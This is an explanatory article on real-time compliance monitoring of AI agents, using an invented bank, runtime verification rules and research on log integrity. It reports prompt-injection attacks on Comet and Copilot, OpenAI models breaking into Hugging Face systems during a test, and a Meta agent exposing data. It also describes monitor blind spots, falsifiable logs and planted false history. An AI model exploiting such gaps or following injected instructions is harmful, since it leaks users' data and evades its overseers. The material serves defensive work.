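# Real-time AI compliance monitoring as a safeguard against failures of other AI systems

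## What is real-time AI compliance monitoring?

Real-time AI compliance monitoring uses automated systems to check, while an AI system is running, that it follows the rules that apply to it and that its safeguards work. The rules may come from a law, a regulator, a contract or the organisation's own policy. The checking systems range from short programs that compare a setting with its required value to language models that read an AI system's messages and judge whether they break a rule. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that major regulators and AI developers now agree on the need for such monitoring, but that no mature infrastructure yet exists for the number and complexity of the systems companies deploy.

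### Controls, monitors and monitored systems

A control is a rule, limit or safeguard that an organisation adopts to prevent or detect a particular failure. The word comes from accounting, where a typical control requires two signatures on a large payment. A control failure occurs when a control is absent, switched off, misconfigured or ineffective, whether or not harm follows. For example, a fire door wedged open is a control failure even if there is no fire. The monitor is the automated system that checks the conduct or controls of an AI system, which is called the monitored system.

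Take an invented bank whose AI agents open accounts for 10,000 applicants a day. (All figures for this bank are illustrative.) An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling software tools, as well as producing text. The bank's agents read an applicant's documents, query the bank's identity-check service, rate the risk that the applicant will launder money, and then open the account or refuse it. They rate 2% of applicants, or 200 a day, as high-risk. The bank has adopted three controls:

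- No account opens before the applicant has passed the identity check.
- The agents send no personal data outside the bank.
- A human employee approves every high-risk client before the account opens.

### The state of a control and the conduct of an agent

For each of these controls, a monitor can check whether the control is in place (its state) or whether an agent followed it in a given case (the agent's conduct).

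| Control | State | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Does the account software refuse a request without a passed check? | Did this applicant pass the check before the account opened? |
| No personal data outside the bank | Is the filter on outgoing traffic on, and does it cover every channel the agents can use? | Did this message carry an applicant's details to an outside address? |
| Human approval | Is the approval step switched on, at the risk level the policy requires? | Did the agent ask for approval of this client and wait for the answer? |

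The monitor reads settings and their change history to answer questions about state. To answer questions about conduct, it needs the event log, the time-ordered record of what the agent did.

Companies monitored the state of their controls long before they had AI agents. Compact's *Exploring digital* describes a multinational that moved from quarterly checks of its settings to continuous monitoring across 20 installations of SAP, software that many large firms use to run their finances and purchasing. Quarterly checks make it hard to prove that settings were right all along, because a setting that was correct on 31 March and 30 June may have been wrong for most of May.

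Checking only the state of the controls or only the agents' conduct can miss failures. Suppose the bank's approval step is on, but an agent overlooks a document and rates a high-risk client as ordinary. The step never triggers, and a check of the settings finds nothing wrong. Now suppose a software update switches the approval step off, but the agents keep asking for approval because their instructions still mention it. Every case in the log looks correct, yet nothing would stop an agent that skipped the request. This control failure has not yet caused harm, and only a check of the control's state would find it.

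Answering both questions still leaves some failures undetected. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats a control as effective only if it is correctly implemented, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. If the employee at the bank approves all 200 high-risk clients in ten minutes, the approval step is on and the agents have obeyed, but the desired outcome is missing. A monitor can catch this only if somebody has thought to measure it, for instance by recording how long each approval takes.

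### How monitoring differs from testing and from audit

Before release, developers test an AI system with prepared inputs, including hostile ones meant to provoke a violation (red-teaming). *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) points out two limits of such tests when run offline. The tests produce a score, but nothing enforces it once the system is in use. They also lack the history of the live session, so they cannot account for details such as whether a customer gave consent ten minutes ago.

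An assessment can also go out of date. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) coins the phrase "compliance fiction" for the assumption that a system that passed an assessment still complies later. That assumption can fail because users make requests nobody foresaw and suppliers replace the underlying model. Srikumar and Nguyen give examples of failures in products from companies that had done safety testing. Hidden text on a web page directed Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, to a user's banking site to extract login details. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker email the assistant instructions to send out a user's sensitive files. Testing missed these failures, though a monitor might have missed them too.

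A periodic audit looks back at a system in use, usually once a year or once a quarter, and traditionally by sample. *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), a master's thesis that surveys the field, contrasts this with continuous auditing, in which software tests every transaction. A sample can miss violations. The bank, for example, takes on 73,000 high-risk clients a year. If the agents skip the approval in 1% of these cases, there are 730 violations, and an auditor who checks 60 files at random has about a 55% chance (0.99 to the power of 60) of finding none of them. Periodic audits can also find failures late. If the approval step stops working the day after a quarterly check, some 18,000 high-risk clients can open accounts without approval before the next one.

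An auditor can ask whether a control is the right one and whether the bank's definition of "high-risk" makes sense, while a monitor only checks against the control it is given. Walker quotes a 2010 NIST warning that near-real-time monitoring of weak controls can produce a false sense of security.

Srikumar and Nguyen also consider a more basic objection, that agents should be built so that they cannot do harm instead of being monitored. An agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to the outside, cannot leak data however it behaves. They answer that constraints require someone to have predicted the failure, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. This is only partly right, because a monitor with a fixed rule also depends on someone having foreseen something. But the rule can specify the forbidden result, such as an account without an identity check, without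 listing the many ways an agent might reach it. The constraints need monitoring too, since a sandbox with a misconfigured exit is itself a control failure.

### What "real-time" covers

The fastest monitors intervene before the monitored system acts. Kahani and colleagues built one, C-Trace, to enforce parts of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It sits between an AI agent and its tools, examines every tool call and message, and then lets it pass, removes the offending data or blocks it. In their running example, a user tells a shop's customer-service agent that they agreed to marketing the day before. The agent believes the claim and tries to call the tool that sends marketing emails. C-Trace looks for a consent entry, which only the shop's opt-in mechanism can create, finds none, and blocks the call. The drawback is that every action has to wait for C-Trace's decision.

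An alerting monitor lets the action proceed and raises an alarm within seconds, while a reviewing monitor checks the record some hours later. If the bank's 10,000 account openings are spread evenly over 24 hours, about seven accounts open every minute. When the identity check fails, three or four accounts have been wrongly opened by the time an alert arrives after 30 seconds, compared with more than 3,300 by the time of a review after eight hours. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a March 2026 case in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. An alert within seconds could have shortened that exposure, but a review every few hours might not have.

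Dempsey and colleagues use the related word "continuous" in their guide to mean frequent enough to support decisions about risk, and they add that data collection always happens at discrete intervals, however short. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *The CPAS / CCM experiences*, defined "real-time monitoring" more strictly, as checks made during a process, with the ability to interrupt or alter it. When software takes figures from a system's ordinary daily reports, he called it measurement. By his definition, an overnight review of the bank's logs would not be real-time monitoring. A buyer offered a "real-time" monitor therefore has to ask how long after an event it gives a verdict, and whether it can stop anything.

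### Origins in auditing

The idea is more than thirty years older than AI agents. It arose when companies moved their books from paper into databases and auditors lost the documents they used to inspect. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018, reprinted from 1989) proposed embedded audit modules, which are sections of code inside a business application that automatically collect evidence for an auditor as the application runs. The paper showed how to build the modules with INGRESS, a commercial database system, and added an interface through which the auditor could retrieve the stored evidence.

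Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories went on to automate the comparison of evidence with expectations. Vasarhelyi and Halper designed the Continuous Process Auditing System for the company's internal auditors and describe it in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (2018, first published in 1991). According to Vasarhelyi's later account, copies of management reports travelled over a network to a separate workstation, where software extracted key figures, such as the number of bills due and the number held back because of serious data errors. The software compared each figure with a standard and also tested relationships between figures. For example, the amount billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed a data check, adjusted for the change in invoices held over. The software raised an alarm when a deviation exceeded a set threshold.

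Vasarhelyi drew on experience with the system to recommend several levels of alarm, from minor faults in the auditing system itself up to a serious crisis that top management should hear about. Tests that auditors would normally perform once a year could now run daily. He acknowledged that starting up probably took more effort than a traditional audit, and that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set sensible thresholds.

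Alles, Tostes and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous auditing*, note that American and Canadian accountants' bodies took up continuous auditing only in 1999. By June 2006, according to a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey they cite, half of US companies used continuous auditing techniques of some sort. They also observe that continuous auditing merges control testing and transaction testing, because a test of a transaction also tests the automated controls around it. At the bank, each account opening that the monitor inspects is also a small test of the identity check.

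A Siemens project is a closer precursor of today's monitors because it monitored the controls themselves. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) reports on a pilot in the company's US internal IT audit department. The monitor ran as an independent system on top of Siemens' business software, which it could read but not change. Walker gives figures from a later publication on the project. One site audit took almost 70 person-days, and Siemens could reach each site only once every two years. The audit team first guessed that it could automate 25% of the audit steps and ended at 68%, with many of the automated steps running daily. The gain came partly from rewriting the procedures to separate the steps that a formal rule could express from those that required judgement. The pilot also produced too many alarms, so the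 team arranged them in a hierarchy and sent each one to the person whose role it concerned.

Continuous monitoring entered official US government guidance through computer security. A 2002 law required federal agencies to assess their security controls at least once a year. In NIST's 2011 guide, Dempsey and colleagues described how to do so more often, using tools such as vulnerability scanners, which search computers for known weaknesses, to collect and report much of the data. They wrote that many parts of such a programme are hard to automate, and that agencies must still assess all their controls regularly, including those that no tool can monitor.

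### What changed with AI

The monitored systems in this history were conventional programs. A billing program handles the same input the same way until someone changes the program. An auditor could therefore test an automated control once, confirm later that nobody had changed the program, and conclude that the control still worked.

That inference fails for an AI agent. The model decides during each conversation which tool to call, what data to pass to it and what to disclose. Kahani and colleagues write that the same deployment can therefore comply in one dialogue and break the law in another, even with the same code, prompt and model weights (the numbers set by training). They tested their monitor largely with dialogues designed to provoke violations, so their results don't show how often agents commit violations with ordinary customers. Still, the possibility changes what the bank must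 check. It can infer from an unchanged configuration that the approval step is still on, but very little about whether the agents rated today's applicants correctly. The stakes have also risen because agents increasingly take actions, while earlier systems only answered questions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

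AI also changed what a monitor can read. The checks at AT&T and Siemens were rule-based, meaning that each applied a fixed, formally stated condition and produced the same result for the same record. Rule-based checks work well on numbers, settings and the order of events, but badly on free text. Suppose one of the bank's agents receives a letter in a language it handles poorly and pastes it into an outside translation service. A rule-based check can search the outgoing text for strings that look like passport numbers, but it will miss a sentence saying that the applicant is the widow who lives above the bakery in a named village, which identifies her just as surely.

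A language model can recognise that sentence as personal data. Monitors now use such models as AI judges, asking them whether a record breaks a rule written in ordinary language. Dussert contrasts this with older automatic methods of evaluating text, which compared it word by word with a human reference and missed differences of meaning. Machines may therefore be able to carry out some of the audit steps that Siemens had to leave to human judgement, and forecasts that AI will make compliance cheap rest partly on that possibility. Monitors also still use fixed rules. C-Trace first works out from free text which categories of data an event involves and what purpose it serves, then applies fixed logical rules to the result. Kahani and colleagues say that the rule-checking engine is not new.

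AI judges can be less consistent than the billing auditors' formula, which always gave the same answer for the same figures and which anyone could recompute. Dussert found that small judge models can reach different verdicts on the same material when only the order of the questions changes. A bank that uses an AI judge therefore has to check the judge as well as the agents.

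## What must a monitor be able to see?

A monitor can only check what reaches it as data. That data comes from seven main sources:

- **An inventory of AI systems:** which agents and models the organisation runs, who owns each one and what it is for.
- **Configuration settings:** which safeguards are on, and at what thresholds.
- **Permissions:** the tools, data and outside addresses an agent can reach.
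- **Tool calls:** each request an agent makes to other software, with its arguments (the values it passes, such as a recipient's address) and the result.
- **Data access:** which files and customer records the agent read.
- **Outputs:** the messages and documents it produced.
- **The chain of thought:** the written reasoning a language model produces before it answers or acts, where the model's supplier provides it.

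An agent's permissions can reveal a problem before the agent acts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is allowed to email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer.

For the invented bank, the three controls need these sources:

| Control | Settings and permissions | Records of what the agent did | Records from other software |
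|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The rule in the account software; any other route by which an agent could open an account | The call to the identity-check service, its result and the time the account opened | The identity-check service's own log; the list of opened accounts |
| No personal data outside the bank | The outgoing filter; the addresses and tools the agents can reach | Data access, tool-call arguments and the text of outgoing messages | The log of the network gateway |
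| Human approval | The approval step and its risk threshold | The documents the agent read, its risk rating and its request for approval | The approval software's log, written under the employee's login |

All three controls also depend on the inventory, because an unlisted agent gets no checks. None of them strictly needs the chain of thought. It would help most with the third, where it might show that an agent overlooked a document when rating a client as ordinary.

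### Coverage limits what a detector can achieve

Coverage is the share of relevant systems and events that the monitor can see. Suppose the bank's agents commit 100 violations in a month, and the monitor has 80% coverage and flags 95% of the violations it sees (its detection rate). It sees 80 violations and flags 76 of them. Of the 24 it misses, 20 were outside its coverage. A perfect detection rate would raise the number flagged only to 80. Increasing coverage to 90% instead would raise it to about 86.

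This calculation assumes that violations are as common in the unseen part of the bank as in the rest. They are probably more common there, because nobody applies controls to undeclared systems. If the unseen part contained half of the violations, the monitor would flag only 47 or 48 of the 100. The bank might not notice the difference if it tests the monitor by planting known violations only in systems the monitor covers, because it would measure a 95% detection rate either way.

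Coverage can also be nearly complete in one place and absent in another. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents misses less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in custom or local set-ups. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concludes in its technical report on the incident that its production safeguards, which it had switched off for the test, would have detected the activity as unsafe.

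### Undeclared and local systems

Many employees use AI that their employer has not approved, which researchers call shadow AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. It also quotes one vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI systems. A vendor's figure deserves caution, but it suggests that 80% coverage may be a generous assumption.

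The usual ways of finding software work poorly here. A list of installed programs omits a home-made script of a few dozen lines, because the script has no installer. Network monitoring shows an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and it misses laptops outside the company's network. A model that runs locally on a laptop may create no outside traffic.

A monitor can also look for behaviour typical of agents, such as keeping a connection open to a remote service while running commands, but ordinary developer tools do this too. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service with no AI in it. Their tool, Agent Detector, therefore combines behaviour with evidence of identity, such as the name of the remote service, configuration files and Windows' records of which programs have run. They tested it on one workstation with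 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most of the runs.

The tool's main weakness was that it takes a snapshot only once an hour, so an agent that worked on and off appeared in only about one scan in three. If the scans are independent, eight scans would have a 96% chance of finding such an agent (1 − (2/3)⁸), but an agent that runs once and disappears may leave nothing to find. The tool also missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows.

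*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for undeclared AI systems in data that engineers already collect. Developers often connect their AI applications to an observability platform such as LangSmith or Datadog, which stores a trace of each model call for debugging. In the proposed design, a program regularly reads these traces and checks whether the system behind each one is on the company's register of AI systems. If it isn't, the program adds it as "pending review" and asks an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level.

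The test covered much less than the design. Bandara and colleagues report a single run, on 6 April 2026, on the workspace of one company, Acme Financial Services. The run used eight connected services, which did not include Datadog. The software found an undeclared model, a custom classifier in production use, by comparing the models active on Amazon's Bedrock platform with the register. The scan of LangSmith traces found other problems, but no undeclared system.

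Bandara and colleagues also did not measure how many systems their software missed, which would have required planting some and counting how many it found. An application that sends no traces and runs outside the connected cloud accounts appears in neither source, so their approach cannot eliminate the category of unknown AI systems, although they write that it does.

### Commercial products

Software companies sell inventories and compliance checks of this kind, and most public information about them comes from the companies themselves. *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, a Microsoft blog post from November 2026, presents a compliance dashboard for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents. Microsoft claims that the dashboard can confirm that controls are in place and working across a customer's "entire fleet". Administrators can set policies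 on models, agent types, tools, outgoing network addresses and safety filters, then look up which agents violate a policy or which policy a particular agent violates.

These policies mostly concern the state of controls, so the bank would still need the event log to check its agents' conduct.

OneTrust, which sells compliance software, claimed in a March 2026 announcement that its product continuously discovers every AI agent, model and dataset in a customer's environment and "eliminates blind spots" (carried in Help Net Security, *OneTrust expands AI governance with real-time monitoring and guardrail enforcement*). The announcement includes no test results. It lists connections to large AI platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Azure Foundry and Databricks, but these would not normally reveal a script on an employee's laptop that uses a private account. A buyer could check the claim by setting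 up several kinds of undeclared agent and counting how many the product finds.

### Split logs, storage and sampling

Even when a company has declared all its systems, it may hold only part of the record. If the bank rents its language model and buys its identity checks from outside, each supplier has some of the logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, describes this as a common obstacle. Workshop participants said they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Suppliers may also be unable to share logs that contain personal data or that they have promised other customers to keep confidential.

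Cost also limits what a monitor can see. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank whose agents take on clients could not practically retain and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. If each applicant to the invented bank required 40 model calls of 100 kilobytes each (illustrative figures), the agents would produce 40 gigabytes a day, or about 15 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk. Searching those records, protecting them and running AI checks on them would cost more than storing them. Agents that work for hours on a single task would produce far more data.

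Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging less detail and concentrating on high-stakes agents. They point out that network engineers faced a similar problem and turned to sampling, for example by logging one packet in 1,000.

Sampling works well for failures that repeat. If the bank's identity check is off for an hour, about 417 accounts open without it, and a log of every tenth account would include about 42 of them. But if an agent sends one applicant's passport number to an outside address, the same sample has only a 10% chance of including that message. The bank should therefore keep complete records wherever a single violation would be serious.

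Using risk to decide which records to keep in full can also go wrong. If the bank keeps full records only for the 200 clients a day its agents rate as high-risk, it loses the evidence about high-risk clients the agents wrongly rated as ordinary.

### What makes a log trustworthy

A monitor that reads a false log will reach false conclusions, so it matters who writes the log. The harness, the software that runs an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually logs what happened. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that only the harness wrote the log in all of them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

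A log can also be incomplete without malice. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified release of the coding agent SWE-agent. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made.

The usual safeguard is an append-only log, where software can add entries but not change existing ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a version in which each entry has a serial number and a hash, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. An edited entry no longer matches its hash, and a deleted one leaves a gap in the serial numbers.

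A person with full control of the storage could still rewrite the entire chain. To guard against this, the operator can regularly deposit the latest hash in a place where the operator cannot change it. An outside service can also provide a trusted timestamp, which proves that an entry existed by a certain time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that without such outside help, an append-only log requires everyone else to trust the company that runs it.

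These methods protect entries after the software has written them, but they don't show that the entries are true or that every event was recorded. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain, then made it omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chain logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

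Zhao proves that an agent's own log is never enough to confirm a claim such as "a person approved every external email". An agent that sends two approved emails in a month can have the same log as one that also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. Anyone who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, and "every email had approval" would be wrong in the second.

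Confirming the claim therefore requires a record that neither the agent nor the team running it controls, such as the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through. Disproving it is easier, because one unapproved email is enough, provided the record of approvals is complete. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao recommends reporting the claim as undecidable.

At the bank, then, an agent's note that "the employee approved" is weak evidence. The approval software should record each approval itself, naming the employee and the client, and the monitor should compare these records with the list of opened accounts. If 200 high-risk accounts opened on a day with 199 approvals, one approval is missing, whatever the agent's log contains.

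Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by keeping a second record outside the harness, at the points where the harness called the model and acted on its surroundings. They treated anything found only in the outside record as an omission from the harness's log and anything found only in the log as a fabrication. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

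Readers without a second record did much worse on another set of 115 altered logs. A human panel noticed 37% of the alterations, and one of the better AI readers noticed 49%. The experiments used coding tasks in an environment the researchers controlled, so a bank with many outside suppliers would find it harder to keep an independent record of everything its agents do.

### Privacy and a shared log format

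A complete log of the bank's agents would contain the identity documents, addresses and incomes of 10,000 new applicants a day, and would give thieves another place to steal them from. In the 2,847 traces that Bandara and colleagues scanned, their software found 112 full names, 43 email addresses and 7 strings that looked like Australian tax numbers. If the bank sent such traces to an outside observability platform, it could break its rule against sending personal data outside the bank. Removing names may not solve the problem. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can be enough to identify a user.

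The bank could store a hash of each document instead of the document. The hash would prove which file an agent had sent, but an AI judge could not use it to decide whether the file contained personal data. *aiAuthZ* describes a compromise in which the system keeps the encrypted content for a limited time and then erases it. The hashes remain, so the chain still passes verification, but nobody can re-examine the content. Companies can also limit who reads the logs. OpenAI's monitor reads whole conversations of the company's internal coding agents, including their chains of thought, but IT Brief Australia reports that it shows people only the interactions that appear problematic.

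Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format for agent logs, with rules on privacy, access and retention built in from the start. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for the data that software produces about its own operation, already provides part of such a format. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) explains that OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define standard names for the model, its provider, the type of operation and the amount of text processed. The conventions now also cover agents and their tools, but their official status is still "Development". Another standard, W3C Trace Context, attaches an identifier to each request as it passes between services, which makes it possible to match logs from different companies. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging reached its final-draft stage in August 2026.

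Logs that share a vocabulary can still lack information a monitor needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that two tools can both identify a model call without being able to reconstruct what it changed. According to the summary of compliance guides in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log should include the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data involved and its sensitivity, the operation, the result of the policy check and a tamper-evident timestamp. The software should record these when the event happens, not reconstruct them later.

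Zhao found that the minimum log fields in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. If the bank logged only those fields, it would know that an agent had sent a message but not whether it went to someone outside the bank.

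## How is a rule turned into a check that runs by itself?

A rule starts as a sentence in a law or a company policy. Before a monitor can apply it, people have to translate it into a condition on recorded data. For the invented bank's identity check, the translation takes six steps:

| Step | Identity check at the bank |
|---|---|
| Duty | The law requires the bank to know who its customers are, so that criminals cannot use it to launder money. |
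| Control | No account opens before the applicant has passed the identity check. |
| Measurable condition | For every account that opens, the identity-check service has an earlier "pass" for the same applicant. |
| Data needed | The service's log and the account software's log, with a time and an applicant number in every entry |
| Check | A program reads the entries in order and looks for an account without an earlier pass. |
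| Response | The monitor blocks the account or alerts an employee. |

The duty concerns who the customer is, but the condition only concerns the order of entries in two logs. Someone at the bank therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a pass, because a program can't settle unclear cases as they come up, the way people applying a written policy can. For example, they have to decide whether to accept a check from two years ago, a check on a passport that has since expired, or a branch employee's in-person inspection of a passport for which the service has no entry.

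*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) proposes that a programmer and a lawyer turn the rule into a check together. They first list and define the events the rule refers to. They then write the rule, mark which events the software can report, prevent or bring about, and test whether a monitor could enforce the rule. A program can run this test, but engineers have to judge whether the system reports every event, and lawyers have to judge whether the rule is an acceptable reading of the law.

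Mistakes are easy to make at this stage. DAPRECO, a collection of more than 900 formulas, is meant to cover most of the GDPR. When Hublet and colleagues converted some of its provisions into enforceable rules, they found several inaccuracies. Their own corrections come from a preliminary study that did not involve lawyers.

The response also depends on the software. A monitor can block an account only if the account software requires the monitor's approval first. Otherwise, the monitor can only raise an alert.

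### Runtime verification

In runtime verification, a program compares the record of a running system with a formally stated rule. It can do this without using any information about how the system works inside, so it can check both AI agents and billing software.

The first step is to turn the log into a sequence of typed events, each with a name, a time and a few values, leaving out most of its detail. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searched a database, read a record, called a tool to confirm a deletion and then deleted the record. The paper's software reduced these four calls to two events, an approval and a destructive action, which satisfied the rule "no destructive action without an earlier approval". In another run, the only event left was a data export, and the monitor flagged it because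 no approval came before it.

The bank's identity rule also needs only two types of event: `verified(a)`, which means that applicant *a* passed the identity check, and `opened(a)`, which means that *a*'s account opened. In words, the rule is that no account opens before the bank has verified the applicant's identity. In temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms for time, it becomes:

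```
ALWAYS ( FORALL a. opened(a) IMPLIES ONCE verified(a) )
```

ALWAYS means at every point in the log, and ONCE means at some point up to now. The formula therefore means that whenever an applicant's account opens, that applicant has passed the check by then. Logicians write this as □ ∀a (opened(a) → ◆ verified(a)).

Small details of the formula matter. ONCE includes the present moment, so if the log groups both events under a single time, the formula accepts them even if the account opened a fraction of a second too early. ONCE also never expires. If an applicant passes on Monday and the police report the passport stolen on Tuesday, the formula still allows the account to open on Wednesday. The bank could fix this with the operator SINCE, by requiring that nobody has withdrawn the pass since the applicant obtained it:

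```
opened(a) IMPLIES ( NOT withdrawn(a) ) SINCE verified(a)
```

A rule can also include a time limit. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule under which consent to export data lasts 24 hours. The monitor accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export when it was made 48 hours after consent.

### Running the rule on two logs

To apply the formula, the monitor uses a state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as events arrive. The bank's monitor runs one for each applicant. This table gives the next state for each event:

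| Current state | Identity check passed | Account opened | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not verified (start) | Verified | Violation | Not verified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Applicant A's log complies with the rule:

| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A sends documents | Not verified |
| 09:01 | A passes the identity check | Verified |
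| 09:02 | A's account opens | Verified |

Applicant B's log does not:

| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| 09:03 | B sends documents | Not verified |
| 09:04 | The identity-check service times out | Not verified |
| 09:05 | B's account opens | Violation |
| 09:09 | B passes the identity check | Violation |

The monitor raises an alarm at 09:05, and the pass four minutes later doesn't cancel it. A nightly comparison of the list of accounts with the list of passes would find nothing wrong, because by then B is on both lists. It would also have to compare the times.

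The events must also include the applicant's number. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns that without such an identifier, a monitor can't distinguish approval for one task from approval for another. At the bank, the monitor would then count A's pass at 09:01 as approval for B's account.

A monitor that blocks actions must also distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. Suppose it stops B's account from opening at 09:05. If its state machine has moved to "Violation", it will stay there, and the monitor will refuse B's legitimate second request after the pass at 09:09. Ferrando describes an alternative that checks each request against completed actions and records failed attempts separately for auditors. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives a way to build this. The monitor works out which state the requested action would lead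 to. If that state is forbidden, it blocks the action and keeps the old state.

The identity rule is an example of precedence, where one event must come before another. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, lists two other common patterns. Absence means that an event must never happen, as in the bank's ban on sending personal data outside. Response means that one event must follow another, such as an answer after a customer's complaint. A monitor can't detect a violation of a response rule until the deadline passes. If there is no deadline, it can never detect one, because the required event might still happen. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) therefore gives its monitor a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides compliance and violation.

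### Rules without the records they need

A precedence rule works only if the log contains the earlier event. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval" on logs that lacked that event. The rules covered deletions, disabled protections, payments, data exports and settings changes. The logs were recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks in which attackers hide hostile instructions in emails and other text the agent reads. For one model, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

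This happened because none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval. Users in AgentDojo send a single message at the start and never get a turn to approve anything. The rules therefore flagged every action they classed as risky, and a simple list of forbidden tools would have given the same verdicts. The bank would have the same problem if its monitor could read the account log but not the identity-check log, because the identity rule would then flag every new account. Approvals are not hard to record in principle. In τ-bench, another collection, agents must ask the user before they change anything, and 52.5% of the runs contained the user's permission before the change.

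More specific rules did better. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval rule with one that flags transfers to a payee who doesn't appear in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of only 25 harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. A rule that relies on history also gives attackers a reason to plant false history, and the researchers could defeat their own rule with text that looked like an entry in a list of payees. They prevented this by trusting a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made.

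### C-Trace, a monitor for the GDPR

C-Trace, the monitor that Kahani and colleagues placed between an AI agent and its tools, applies runtime verification to four duties in the GDPR:

| Duty | Condition that C-Trace checks | Attack used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Before personal data serves a purpose, the log contains consent for that purpose, unless the purpose needs none. | The user falsely claims to have consented earlier. |
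| Purpose limitation | The company's policy lists every purpose the data serves. | The user asks the agent to reuse data for an unlisted purpose, such as analytics. |
| Data minimisation | A tool call carries only the kinds of data listed as necessary for its purpose. | The user asks the agent to collect a date of birth and an identity number for a refund. |
| Erasure | After a person's deletion request, no later event discloses that person's identifier. | The user asks for the person's details after the deletion. |

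Other GDPR duties, such as reporting data breaches, are outside its scope because they don't concern single conversations.

The hard part is the observation model, which turns a conversation into typed events. C-Trace classifies each step as a user message, agent message, tool call, tool result, consent or erasure. It then labels the step with the kinds of personal data it contains and its purpose. An extractor searches the text for personal data, such as an email address or a health record. The purpose comes mainly from a table in the policy that assigns each tool a purpose, so a call to the refund tool counts as customer support.

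Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: a shop assistant, an airline's customer-service agent, a medical agent and FinAssist, which signs up new bank customers. FinAssist is the closest to the invented bank because it processes personal data to meet banks' legal duty to identify their customers. But C-Trace checks only how FinAssist handles that data, and none of the four conditions requires an identity check before an account opens.

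Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues and 100 harmless ones. In half of the harmless dialogues, the user volunteered sensitive information that might confuse a monitor. The researchers told the model, gpt-4o-mini, not to refuse requests, so any protection had to come from the monitor. Without a monitor, FinAssist broke the consent rule in every dialogue designed to make it do so and collected unnecessary data in 42% of the dialogues where it was asked to.

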